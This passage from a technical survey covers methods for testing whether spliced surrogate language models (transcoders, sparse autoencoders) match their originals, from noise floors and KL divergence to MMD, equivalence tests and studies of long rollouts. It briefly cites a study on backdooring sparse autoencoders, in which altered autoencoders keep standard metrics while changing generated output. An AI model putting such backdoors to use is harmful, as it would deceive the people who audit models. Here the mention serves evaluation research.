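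The other source is rounding, which affects even greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". On this prompt, a surrogate that first differed from the original at token 103 would have matched it for as long as the original's own responses all matched each other.

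The answers differed because the number of requests that the server processed together varied. This changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round after each addition, the result can change slightly. When the researchers switched to code that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26, a reasonable slowdown for a drift test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

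Repeating a run on the same software can understate the noise. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical model weights on five inference engines (programs that run trained models) and a reference implementation. With greedy decoding and one request at a time, most engines reproduced their own scores on math and science questions exactly across twelve seeds. But scores differed between engines by up to 16.6 percentage points on one math benchmark. Pape and colleagues therefore recommend reporting variation within an engine separately from variation between engines.

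Many of the largest gaps came from hidden settings. One engine, Ollama, added an extra marker at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words by default. A tester should fix these setup mistakes before measuring the noise floor. Smaller differences remained after the settings matched, because the engines do their arithmetic differently.

This matters for spliced models because researchers often run them in experimental code, while the original may run on a fast commercial engine. Part of the apparent drift would then come from the software, so both models should run in the same code. To check that code, the tester can splice in the transcoders with their error terms added back. This should reproduce the original exactly apart from rounding, so any larger difference points to a bug.

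The floor for KL is slightly above zero. Thinking Machines compared the software that generates text during reinforcement learning with the software that trains the model, and found a KL of around 0.001 with occasional spikes. The quantized Llama model described earlier had a KL of 0.004 nats per token from its original, only about four times as large, though the two figures come from different models and software.

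Deciding which differences count as noise is partly a matter of judgement. For one model that Karvonen and colleagues tested, switching from one common engine to another changed the output about as much as storing part of the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers. They considered this change too large to treat as harmless, so they left the second engine out of their main baseline. A tester who includes every available engine gets a higher noise floor, so a surrogate can pass with larger errors.

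### Sharing random numbers

Maximal coupling makes two models' sampled tokens agree as often as possible, but it requires both distributions at the moment of sampling. A simpler method, called Gumbel-Max sampling, comes close and works with each model separately. For every word in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number *g* from a fixed bell-like distribution with a long right tail. It then picks the word with the highest value of

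logit + temperature × *g*

Each model samples words exactly according to its own probabilities. If the original and the surrogate use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so they pick the same word unless their logits differ enough to change which word scores highest.

With independent draws, two runs of the original agree on what follows "The door was" 46% of the time, and the original and the surrogate agree 40% of the time. With shared random numbers, two runs of the original always agree, apart from rounding, and the original and the surrogate agree 78% of the time, close to the 80% that maximal coupling would give. Sharing random numbers therefore widens the gap from 6 percentage points to 22, so a tester needs far fewer samples to detect the splice.

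In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when an honest run and a reference run used the same random seed and read the same text. At a match rate of exactly 98%, two copies of the same model generating text separately would first differ at the 50th token on average. After that, sharing a seed helps much less because the two copies are reading different text. Sharing a seed therefore works best in a scoring pass, where the second model reads the first model's text and the tester checks which token the second model would have picked at each position.

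Karvonen and colleagues also measured how far the chosen word scored below the reference's pick, which separates near ties from serious errors. This measure detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect 8-bit storage of the working memory. When they adjusted the quantized model's temperature so that its average loss matched the original's, detection by loss fell almost to chance, but detection by shared random numbers still worked.

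### An invented example

Suppose a tester gives 1,000 prompts to a chat model and its surrogate, with the splice covering the prompt. Each model writes 400 tokens per prompt at temperature 1. The table gives invented values for the average KL per token, in nats. To get the noise floor, the tester scores the original's text with the original on two different engines.

| Tokens | Original's text, KL(*P*‖*Q*) | Original's text, KL(*Q*‖*P*) | Surrogate's text, KL(*P*‖*Q*) | Surrogate's text, KL(*Q*‖*P*) | Noise floor |
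|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 101–200 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 201–300 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| 301–400 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| Total | 8.6 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 14.7 | 0.4 |

Every value is at least 20 times the noise floor, so a change of software can't explain the divergence. On the original's text, KL(*P*‖*Q*) rises by 0.003 from the first bin to the last. If resampling whole prompts gives a margin of error of 0.002 on each value, that rise could be chance. On the surrogate's text, KL(*P*‖*Q*) doubles over the same bins. The positions and the splice are the same in both columns, so context length alone can't explain the doubling. The surrogate's own text creates contexts in which it matches the original less well.

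Over the full sequence, KL(*P*‖*Q*) is 8.6 nats and KL(*Q*‖*P*) is 14.7 nats. Reversing the KL on the original's text accounts for 0.8 nats of the difference, and switching to the surrogate's text accounts for the other 5.3. Measuring only the first 100 tokens of the surrogate's rollouts and multiplying by four would give a KL(*Q*‖*P*) of 9.2 nats, but the actual total is 60% higher.

The tester also runs the greedy test. The surrogate's top choice differs from the original's at 4% of positions on text the original generated and 7% on text the surrogate generated. When the original runs on a second engine, its top choice changes at 0.4% of positions. If mismatches on the original's text were independent, the surrogate would match the original for about 24 tokens before the first mismatch, and the original on a second engine would match for about 250. Fewer than 2% of the surrogate's rollouts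 would still match at token 100, so the tester could not detect the growth in the last three bins from the first mismatch alone.

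## Comparing whole outputs and behaviour

The original and the surrogate can produce different words early in a response and still reach the same answer. They can also agree on nearly every token but differ on the one that determines whether the response is a refusal. Comparing finished responses therefore requires a rule for which differences matter, and enough sampled responses to tell a real difference from chance.

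### Right and wrong answers

A program can check answers to math problems and programming tasks. Each model writes a full response, the program marks it right or wrong, and the tester compares the two models' scores. Differences in wording don't affect the scores because the program checks only the result.

A surrogate can be as accurate as the original but solve different problems. For example, it might fail 100 problems that the original solves and solve 100 that the original fails. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, therefore compare results prompt by prompt. They adapt McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the prompts where exactly one of the two models is right. If the models are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these prompts.

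Suppose the original gets 500 of 1,000 prompts right and the surrogate gets 470. The original alone is right on 70 prompts, and the surrogate alone on 40. If either model were equally likely to be the one that got each of these 110 prompts right, the original would get at least 70 of them only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. A tester who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of prompts would calculate a 9% probability of a gap at least this large in the original's favour, and might well dismiss it as noise.

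Kübler and colleagues ran their test on compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 25,000 questions. Storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.79 percentage points, but if the two models were equally accurate, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 59,000 tests. Rerunning the original, or moving it to other software or hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results between right and wrong, with no significant loss of accuracy. One quantized version flipped 8.7% and also lost no measurable accuracy, so they consider flips a poor sign of degradation.

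Flips, where one model answers correctly and the other doesn't, matter more for a surrogate because it is meant to match the original, including its mistakes. A flip rate well above the rate between repeated runs of the original is evidence against the surrogate, even if both models have the same accuracy. The flip rate doesn't count questions where the two models give different wrong answers, so the tester should also compare the final answers.

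### Rates of a named behavior

To compare behaviors that have no correct answer to check against, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, the tester defines the behavior, labels every output and compares how often each model does it. The definition has to account for the ways a damaged model fails. If every output that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, a surrogate that responds to dangerous requests with gibberish will look more compliant than the original. A separate label for incoherent answers avoids this.

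Overall rates have the same weakness as accuracy scores, because two models can each refuse 10% of prompts without refusing the same ones. Comparing refusals prompt by prompt shows whether they match. With sampling, the original may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so the tester also needs to know how often this happens.

Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with" is a quick way to label refusals, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. Another language model can serve as a judge. It can label a single output using the definition, or compare one output from each model and classify them as equivalent or different. Asking the judge to pick the better output, a common use of such judges, would not test whether the models match, because a surrogate that improves on the original is still an inaccurate copy.

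A judge's mistakes can shrink the measured gap between the two models or create a false one. Suppose the original refuses 10% of requests and the surrogate 15%. If the judge misses a tenth of the refusals and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers, the measured rates are 13.5% and 17.75%, and the gap falls from 5 points to 4.25. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. If the surrogate's prose is clumsier and the judge more often mistakes clumsy answers for refusals, the measured rates will differ even if the true rates are equal. Hand-labelling a sample of outputs from each model would expose this problem. Judges may also favor whichever answer comes first, so in paired comparisons the tester should test both orders and include some pairs in which both answers come from the original.

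### Testing whether two samples of text differ

Behavior rates only cover behaviors that someone thought to define. A two-sample test instead checks whether two collections of text could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a test that needs only the outputs, for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises.

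The test relies on a kernel, a function *k* that scores the similarity of two texts. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each model's outputs with similarity across the two models:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are independent outputs from the original on the same prompt, and *z* and *z*′ are outputs from the surrogate. In the door example, *k* is 1 if two sampled words match and 0 otherwise. Two draws from the original match 46% of the time, two from the surrogate 42%, and one from each 40%, so the MMD is 0.46 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.08. Identical models would give zero on average. To check whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the outputs between the two groups and recalculates the MMD.

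Gao, Liang and Guestrin got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions where two texts have the same token. They tested it on five chat models, with 25 prompts and about ten 50-token completions per prompt. The kernel's median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions, but it was much lower against a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. A kernel that counts only identical completions as matches can in theory detect any difference, but a small sample of long completions may contain no identical pairs.

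The MMD with the position-counting kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in which tokens appear together. Suppose the original writes "locked so she knocked" half the time and "open so she entered" the other half, while the surrogate writes "locked so she entered" and "open so she knocked" equally often. The MMD is zero because the word frequencies at every position are the same in both models, even though the original never writes either of the surrogate's sentences.

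The tester can also choose a kernel that depends only on whether each answer passes a check, so that the test compares task accuracy. With a refusal label instead, it would compare refusal rates. Kernels range from those sensitive to any change in wording to those sensitive to a single behavior, so the meaning of a difference depends on the kernel chosen.

A spliced surrogate usually differs from its original more than a quantized model does, so a wording-based test will almost certainly find the difference the tester already expected. The size of that difference, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is more useful. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that one company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But MMD only partly reflects differences in ability. Across pairs of model versions, it explained about 39% of the variation in how much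 their scores differed on a programming benchmark. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar scores because both models failed almost every task, one with incorrect code and the other with nonsense.

A 2025 rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues needs less text from the surrogate, which helps if the surrogate is slow to run. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it takes one completion per prompt from the tested model (here, the surrogate) and typically 100 from the reference model (the original). It then checks how highly the tested model's tokens rank under the reference model's probabilities. If the two models match, the ranks follow a uniform distribution.

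### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine text with human text, groups outputs by content instead of matching tokens. A language model converts every output to a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both models into groups. The share of each model's outputs in each group gives two histograms, *P* and *Q*. MAUVE then compares both with a series of mixtures:

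*R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*

MAUVE compares the two models' output histograms, *P* and *Q*, with a mixture of them, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*. It calculates KL(*P*‖*R*) and KL(*Q*‖*R*) for each λ between 0 and 1 and combines the results into a score from near 0 (almost no overlap) to 1 (identical histograms). Using a mixture keeps the KL finite even if one model never produces outputs from some group.

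The vectors MAUVE uses to represent texts determine which differences affect its score. A response that recommends 5 mg of a drug may be grouped with one that recommends 50 mg, because the texts are otherwise alike. Pooling outputs across prompts can also hide opposite differences on individual prompts, just as pooling tokens can. The score also changes with the number of groups and outputs, so a value of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the score for two batches from the original under the same settings. MAUVE is better suited to finding broad changes in topic or style than to certifying a surrogate's answers.

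### Probabilities of whole texts

Anyone who has both models can skip the sampling of labels and compare the probabilities that the two give to complete texts. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* built an experiment on this idea in 2022. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated it as the true language *L*. They sampled a million sentences from it, trained new models on them, and calculated the error of each new model *M* on 500,000 further samples:

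error = ln *M*(*y*) − ln *L*(*y*)

The new models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. They gave too much probability to sentences that the researchers had deliberately garbled.

Part of this result is true by definition. On text sampled from *L*, the average error equals minus the sequence KL, so it can never be positive. The informative findings are that the errors were largest for rare sentences and that some of the lost probability went to malformed text. For a surrogate, the original model provides the true probabilities, so a tester can easily make the same plot. It shows whether the surrogate underestimates mainly the original's unusual answers. But each probability is for one exact wording, so a surrogate that shifts probability from one phrasing to a paraphrase will show errors on both, even if its behavior hasn't changed.

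### Accuracy survives more damage than the distribution

The most complete comparison of these kinds of evidence comes from work on quantized models. Helcig and colleagues call a compressed model task-lossless if it keeps about 99% of the original's average benchmark score, and distribution-lossless if its expected acceptance rate is about 0.99. They calculate that rate from the original's ten most probable tokens at each position.

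They measured how sensitive the output was to each layer, then gave each layer its own precision, from 2 to 8 bits per weight. They then looked for the smallest model that met each standard, using scores from seven benchmarks with answers sampled under three random seeds.

| Model | Bits per weight to keep accuracy | Bits per weight to match the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
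| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

Benchmark accuracy was not sensitive enough to rank the copies by how closely they matched the original. The 4.72-bit version of Qwen3-8B scored 100.3% of the original's average, while the 5.70-bit version scored 99.3%, even though it was the closer copy. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B made with another method kept 99.9% of the original's accuracy, but its acceptance rate was only 0.954. At that rate, even with the best possible coupling, its text would differ from the original's about once every 22 tokens.

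The difference was in the length of the reasoning. On 1,319 grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 2,051 tokens of reasoning before answering. The 5.70-bit version wrote the same number, the 4.72-bit version 2.2% more and a uniform 4-bit version 2.9% more. All four answered between 93.8% and 94.7% of the problems correctly. Measuring response length doesn't require a judge, so a surrogate tester can record it for every rollout.

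To illustrate a 99% acceptance rate, Helcig and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 15 varied prompts with greedy decoding and ran the 5.70-bit version over the same text. The two versions' top choices differed at 124 of 6,531 tokens, or 1.9%. Near ties can push this figure above the 1% rejection rate. The researchers describe all the differences as minor changes in style, spread evenly over the text, and conclude that the errors don't compound.

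The experiment can't support that conclusion because it scored the models on fixed text, where a wrong word couldn't affect later ones. It also didn't continue the text from the alternative words to see what would follow. If mismatches occurred independently at a rate of 1.9%, the texts the two models generated greedily would first differ after about 53 tokens on average.

### Can KL predict accuracy?

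Helcig and colleagues also found that, for small KL, the share of accuracy a model keeps falls roughly in a straight line:

share kept ≈ 1 − α × KL

They estimated α for each model by compressing it once, usually to 4 bits, and measuring both quantities. In a separate experiment, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, math, programming and retrieval. All six kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats per token. Beyond that, math and programming were more sensitive than retrieval, and larger models could diverge further before losing accuracy.

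This is the strongest evidence that per-token scores can predict the quality of complete outputs. The researchers varied the KL deliberately, and many of the tasks required long answers in which the model generated each token from its own earlier output, so any compounding errors would have lowered accuracy.

Their other results show the rule's limits. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.017 and kept 97.9% of its accuracy. A straight line through that point predicts 93.9% for the 3-bit version, whose KL was 0.051, but it kept 96.0%, though Helcig and colleagues warn against relying on 3-bit measurements. The slope also varies greatly between models, so a KL threshold from one model doesn't carry over to another. The 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B had a higher KL than the 4-bit 8B model, 0.024, but lost only 0.1% of its accuracy.

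The rule probably doesn't carry over to sparse surrogates. Few of them have a KL as low as 0.01, so most would fall outside the range where the line holds. Their errors are also less like random noise. Engels and colleagues predicted much of an autoencoder's error from the activation, and found that large and small autoencoders failed on mostly the same contexts. One surrogate with an average KL of 0.01 might have that KL on every prompt, while another has a KL of 0.5 on the 2% of prompts that involve, say, legal reasoning, and zero on the rest. The second could fail nearly all the legal prompts and lose at most 2 percentage points of overall accuracy, or none if the benchmark has no legal questions.

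A tester can measure the relationship for a particular surrogate instead of borrowing it. One way is to splice in only a fraction *t* of the reconstruction error:

*x* + *t*(*x̂* − *x*)

Setting *t* = 0 gives the original model, and *t* = 1 gives the full surrogate. Measuring KL and task success at several values in between produces a curve of how both change as errors with the surrogate's own structure grow. The curve might differ for other behaviors, so refusals, for example, would need a separate one.

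### How many rollouts

A rough formula gives the number of rollouts needed from each model to detect a difference between two rates:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *n* is about 1,560 for rates of 50% and 45%, and about 2,300 for a rise from 1% to 2%.

These figures treat the two sets of results as independent. When both models get the same prompts, the term in square brackets becomes the flip rate minus (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². If 10% of results flip, which Kübler and colleagues consider typical for compressed models, about 310 prompts are enough to detect the 5-point gap. At a flip rate of 30%, the number is about 930. At 50%, it returns to 1,560, because the two models' results then agree no more often than separate coin tosses. Surrogates with large errors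 and sampling at a high temperature both raise the flip rate, so a small pilot test should come first.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3, and on 5,604 of them the model was either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips in two quantized models. Removing prompts this way is riskier for a spliced surrogate, because a rare, very large error can change the answer even on the discarded prompts, where the original is most consistent.

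Measuring rare behaviors takes far more rollouts. If a tester sees no threats in 300 rollouts on different prompts, the rate could still be as high as 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zero occurrences in *n* rollouts give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 rollouts. Finding no threats is also weak evidence that the two models match. If the original makes threats in 0.1% of its answers and the surrogate in 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that 300 of the surrogate's rollouts contain none.

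### Showing that two models are equivalent

Tests like McNemar's assume there is no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. Finding none may only mean that the sample was too small. With 100 independent rollouts per model, a test has only about an 11% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%. Liu and Gandy (2026) also point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that, because no model is perfect, a large enough sample will eventually reveal a difference, however trivial.

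Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the models differ by at least a margin chosen in advance, the smallest difference that would matter. Only evidence against this assumption counts as support for equivalence. For rates, the simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the surrogate's rate is too low and one to rule out that it is too high. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

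| Rollouts per model | Measured rates | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 50% | −11.6 to 11.6 points | No difference found | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.8 to 3.2 points | Difference found | Yes |

If two models both have a true rate of 50%, showing that their rates differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,710 independent rollouts from each for an 80% chance of success. If the true rates differ by 2 points, it takes about 3,400 from each. Using the same prompts for both models reduces these numbers.

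Helcig and colleagues' 99% standard for accuracy sets a margin, but a model can have a measured score above 99% when its true score is lower. For reasoning length, they report no significant difference between the original and the 5.70-bit version, with an average gap of one token. For the other two versions, the differences per problem had a standard deviation of about 600 tokens. If the standard deviation is the same for the 5.70-bit version, the 90% interval is about 27 tokens either side of the measured gap, or 1.3% of the average length. That would support equivalence within 2%, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference.

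Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions by setting a margin on the square root of the MMD formula above. Their more cautious version estimates how far sampling could have moved the measured distance from the true one, and declares equivalence only if the measured distance plus this allowance is below the margin. A simpler version, based on the normal distribution, detects equivalence more often but gives too many false positives when the margin is small. They designed both for numeric vectors, so a tester would first have to convert the texts to vectors, and the tests would miss any difference lost in the conversion.

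A margin on the MMD is harder to choose than one on a refusal rate. Liu and Gandy suggest calculating it from the data as the smallest difference the test could detect with a given power. But that margin reflects the test's sensitivity, so a small sample would make it generous. A tester could instead set the margin to the distance between the original and a quantized version that people already accept as a substitute, and do so before generating any of the surrogate's text.

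## What spliced models have done when left to generate

Few researchers have let a spliced model generate text at length and then measured the result. In the closest studies, researchers replaced anywhere from one layer to nearly every weight matrix of the original model. Some scored the finished answers, some only read samples, and some did not generate text at all.

### A small model rebuilt from pieces of its weights

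Bushnaq and colleagues replaced more of the original model than the other studies did. Their model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (all except the ones that turn tokens into vectors and back) into 38,912 simple pieces called subcomponents, of which about 10,000 are in use. The subcomponents and a small leftover term for each matrix add up exactly to the original weights. A separate network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary), and a mask turns the less important ones down or off. At a typical token, about 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero.

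The surrogate's loss on held-out text depends on the mask. These figures leave out the leftover terms:

| Mask | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
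| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure is for a version that uses every subcomponent at every token, so it is no sparser than the original. The versions that a person might be able to read recover 8% to 12%. That is close to the 10% Gao and colleagues reported for a single autoencoder in GPT-4, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider it a good result for a whole model. They warn that the comparison assumes both originals used their training compute about equally well.

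The researchers also generated text under several masks and compared the samples with the original's. In most cases the surrogate seemed to behave similarly, but they judged this by eye. A model this small already writes loose text, so a moderate difference is hard to see. Reading samples is also a lenient test. When the researchers chose masks to do damage, the surrogate's KL rose to 0.83 nats per token, yet its text still wasn't entirely nonsensical. That KL is about three times the rough estimate for two small Pythia models trained from different seeds.

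An optimizer searched for the damaging masks by adjusting the supposedly removable subcomponents to raise KL as much as possible. KL was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so a value of 40 means that the surrogate assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong tokens.

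The 40 nats came from a search for the worst mask, which an ordinary rollout doesn't perform, so it isn't a forecast. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable. But a sparse surrogate depends on accurate importance estimates, and these may be less accurate on an off-path prefix than on ordinary text. Judging samples by eye can't show how often a rollout runs into a bad mask that is milder than the one the search found.

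### Transcoders scored under the wrong protocol

In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues trained ordinary transcoders for all four MLPs of the same small model to match the original's output distribution. They trained one set on clean inputs and another on the surrogate's own activations, then scored each set on both kinds of input. The table gives the added loss in nats. Each set did best when scored on the kind of input it was trained on.

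| Transcoders trained on | Scored on clean inputs | Scored on the surrogate's own activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| The surrogate's own activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |

Only the right-hand column is for surrogates that can generate text without the original's help. The transcoders with the best score in the table, 0.18, do worst in that column, where their added loss multiplies perplexity by 18 to 33. A tester who saw only the clean score would have no warning of this. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem.

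Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failure to compensation. A transcoder trained on the model's final output can learn to correct errors from the layers below it as well as to imitate its own MLP. If those errors change, the correction introduces an error of its own. Each transcoder in a third set was trained alone in an otherwise intact model, so there were no errors below it to correct. These transcoders added 0.13 to 0.19 nats when spliced in one at a time and 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together, which is worse than the matched sets but not close to a collapse.

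A rollout could cause the same kind of failure. If the surrogate generates text unlike its training text, its reconstruction errors may change, and corrections fitted to the familiar errors may no longer work. This is an inference, because every score in the appendix comes from existing text. The surrogate made of weight pieces added between 0.32 and 0.42 nats under every protocol. It did worse than the best matched transcoders but never broke down, probably because its training had exposed it to many patterns of missing parts. It is unknown whether it would be as stable on text it generates itself.

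### Programs written through one autoencoder

Tasks with checkable answers give firmer evidence than samples read by eye. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) spliced published autoencoders into three chat models and had them solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks graded by automated tests. They used 139 of the tasks and spliced in one autoencoder at a time, testing every layer in turn. The splice started at the last token of the prompt and covered the whole answer, so earlier prompt tokens kept the original model's activations.

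Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 67.6% of the tasks by itself. With an autoencoder spliced in, its median score across 32 layers was 20.1%. It solved none of the tasks at the worst layer and 68.3% at the best, one task more than by itself. The other two models scored higher with an autoencoder spliced in. Gemma 3 4B had a median of 66.2% and a range of 33.8% to 74.8%. Qwen3 1.7B had a median of 63.7% and a range of 48.9% to 71.9%.

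Replacing the activations at one layer can therefore ruin a model's ability to program or leave it almost unchanged. Both the Llama and Qwen autoencoders were trained on the base versions of their models, before chat training, so that can't fully explain the damage to Llama.

Fixed-text scores would have misled a tester about which autoencoders to trust. Ahlers and colleagues calculated loss recovered on web text at three layers of each model. The Llama autoencoders scored between 96.1% and 98.6%, and the Qwen ones scored 21.5%, 63.8% and 76.8%. Yet Qwen solved at least 48.9% of the programming tasks at every layer, including the one that scored 21.5%, while Llama solved a fifth at a typical layer. The test conditions may partly explain the mismatch. The web text came in stretches of only 128 tokens and wasn't code, and nearly all of the prompt in the programming test was free of reconstruction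 errors, which may have protected Qwen.

In the main part of the study, Ahlers and colleagues altered the autoencoders and found that standard autoencoder metrics can stay nearly the same while the generated output changes.

The HumanEval scores are imprecise. With 139 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and Ahlers and colleagues didn't repeat the generations.

### Thousands of tokens of reasoning

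The longest rollouts come from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, on the reasoning of a larger model. Hu and colleagues didn't try to imitate its MLPs from scratch. They kept the base model's MLPs and trained transcoders to supply only what the fine-tuning had changed:

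MLP_base(*x*) + TC(*x*) ≈ MLP_reasoning(*x*)

At each of its 28 layers, the surrogate combines the reasoning model's attention, the base model's MLP and a transcoder. Its five versions averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token at each layer. Every part takes the surrogate's own activations as input, so the surrogate can generate text by itself.

On 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model, the sparsest version of the surrogate differed from the reasoning model in its top choice at 13.6% of positions, and the densest at 9.2%. Hu and colleagues also tested a hybrid with the same attention layers and base MLPs but no transcoders, which differed at 28.5%. To set a practical upper limit on agreement, they fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly, with no sparsity requirement, and this version differed at 8.5%.

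Hu and colleagues then ran the surrogates on three mathematics benchmarks and one of difficult science questions. The surrogates' answers matched the reasoning model's in length, from about 4,000 tokens on the easiest mathematics set to about 13,000 on problems from the AIME 2025 competition. The surrogates usually recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the base model had gained from fine-tuning. The directly fine-tuned MLPs fell short by a comparable amount, so Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to their training text, which came from a different reasoning model, rather than to the transcoders.

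These results are strong evidence against the worst case for accumulating errors, in which the surrogate never recovers from an error. If mismatches were independent at a rate of 9.2%, greedy outputs from the two models would first differ after about 11 tokens on average, so nearly all of a 13,000-token answer would come after the first mismatch. Such a surrogate could hardly solve competition problems, let alone match the original's answer length on each benchmark.

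Token agreement can also overstate how well a surrogate matches the original. The hybrid agreed with the reasoning model at 71.5% of positions, but showed little sign of reasoning when it generated text on its own. Its answers were about 1,200 tokens long, compared with 7,800 for a surrogate with transcoders.

Much of that difference depends on a few words. The surrogate wrote "wait" about 5.5 times per 1,000 tokens, usually as it stopped to reconsider, and the hybrid almost never did. Hu and colleagues traced this hesitation to 5,623 of the surrogate's 229,000 features. Removing them cut the rate to 0.5 and the average answer length from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. A splice that suppressed "wait" would alter only about one token in 200. That change could easily go unnoticed in an average over all positions, but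 it could halve the length of the answers.

Hu and colleagues also checked this finding on the reasoning model. Cancelling the effect of the same features at full strength made its output incoherent, but at half strength its answers became shorter and its accuracy dropped only slightly. Someone using a surrogate as a proxy needs this kind of test, because it compares a prediction from the surrogate's rollouts with rollouts from the original.

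This surrogate had less to approximate than most, however, because it kept the base model's MLPs, which compute most of what an ordinary transcoder would have to reproduce. Hu and colleagues found the change from fine-tuning far easier to approximate than a full MLP. Their results also come from a single pair of models. The study therefore shows that a model with transcoders at every layer can stay coherent for thousands of tokens, but not that a surrogate with all its MLPs replaced would.

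### A layer rewritten in English

At the other extreme, some surrogates are too inaccurate or too slow to generate with. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace part of a model with written explanations in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents on the sixth-layer MLP of Pythia 160M, and had a language model write a short explanation of what activates each latent. To run the rewritten layer, they gave Llama 3 8B each explanation and the text so far, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be. They adjusted the ratings to match how often and how strongly each latent fires, then kept the 32 highest. Unlike in EleutherAI's similar test on Gemma 2, Llama could switch on latents that should have been off.

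The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. When explanations replaced the whole encoder, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15% of the data, which was roughly the same as when Paulo and Belrose deleted the MLP's output. They compared median changes in loss over 10,000 prompts because a few very large changes would have distorted the mean.

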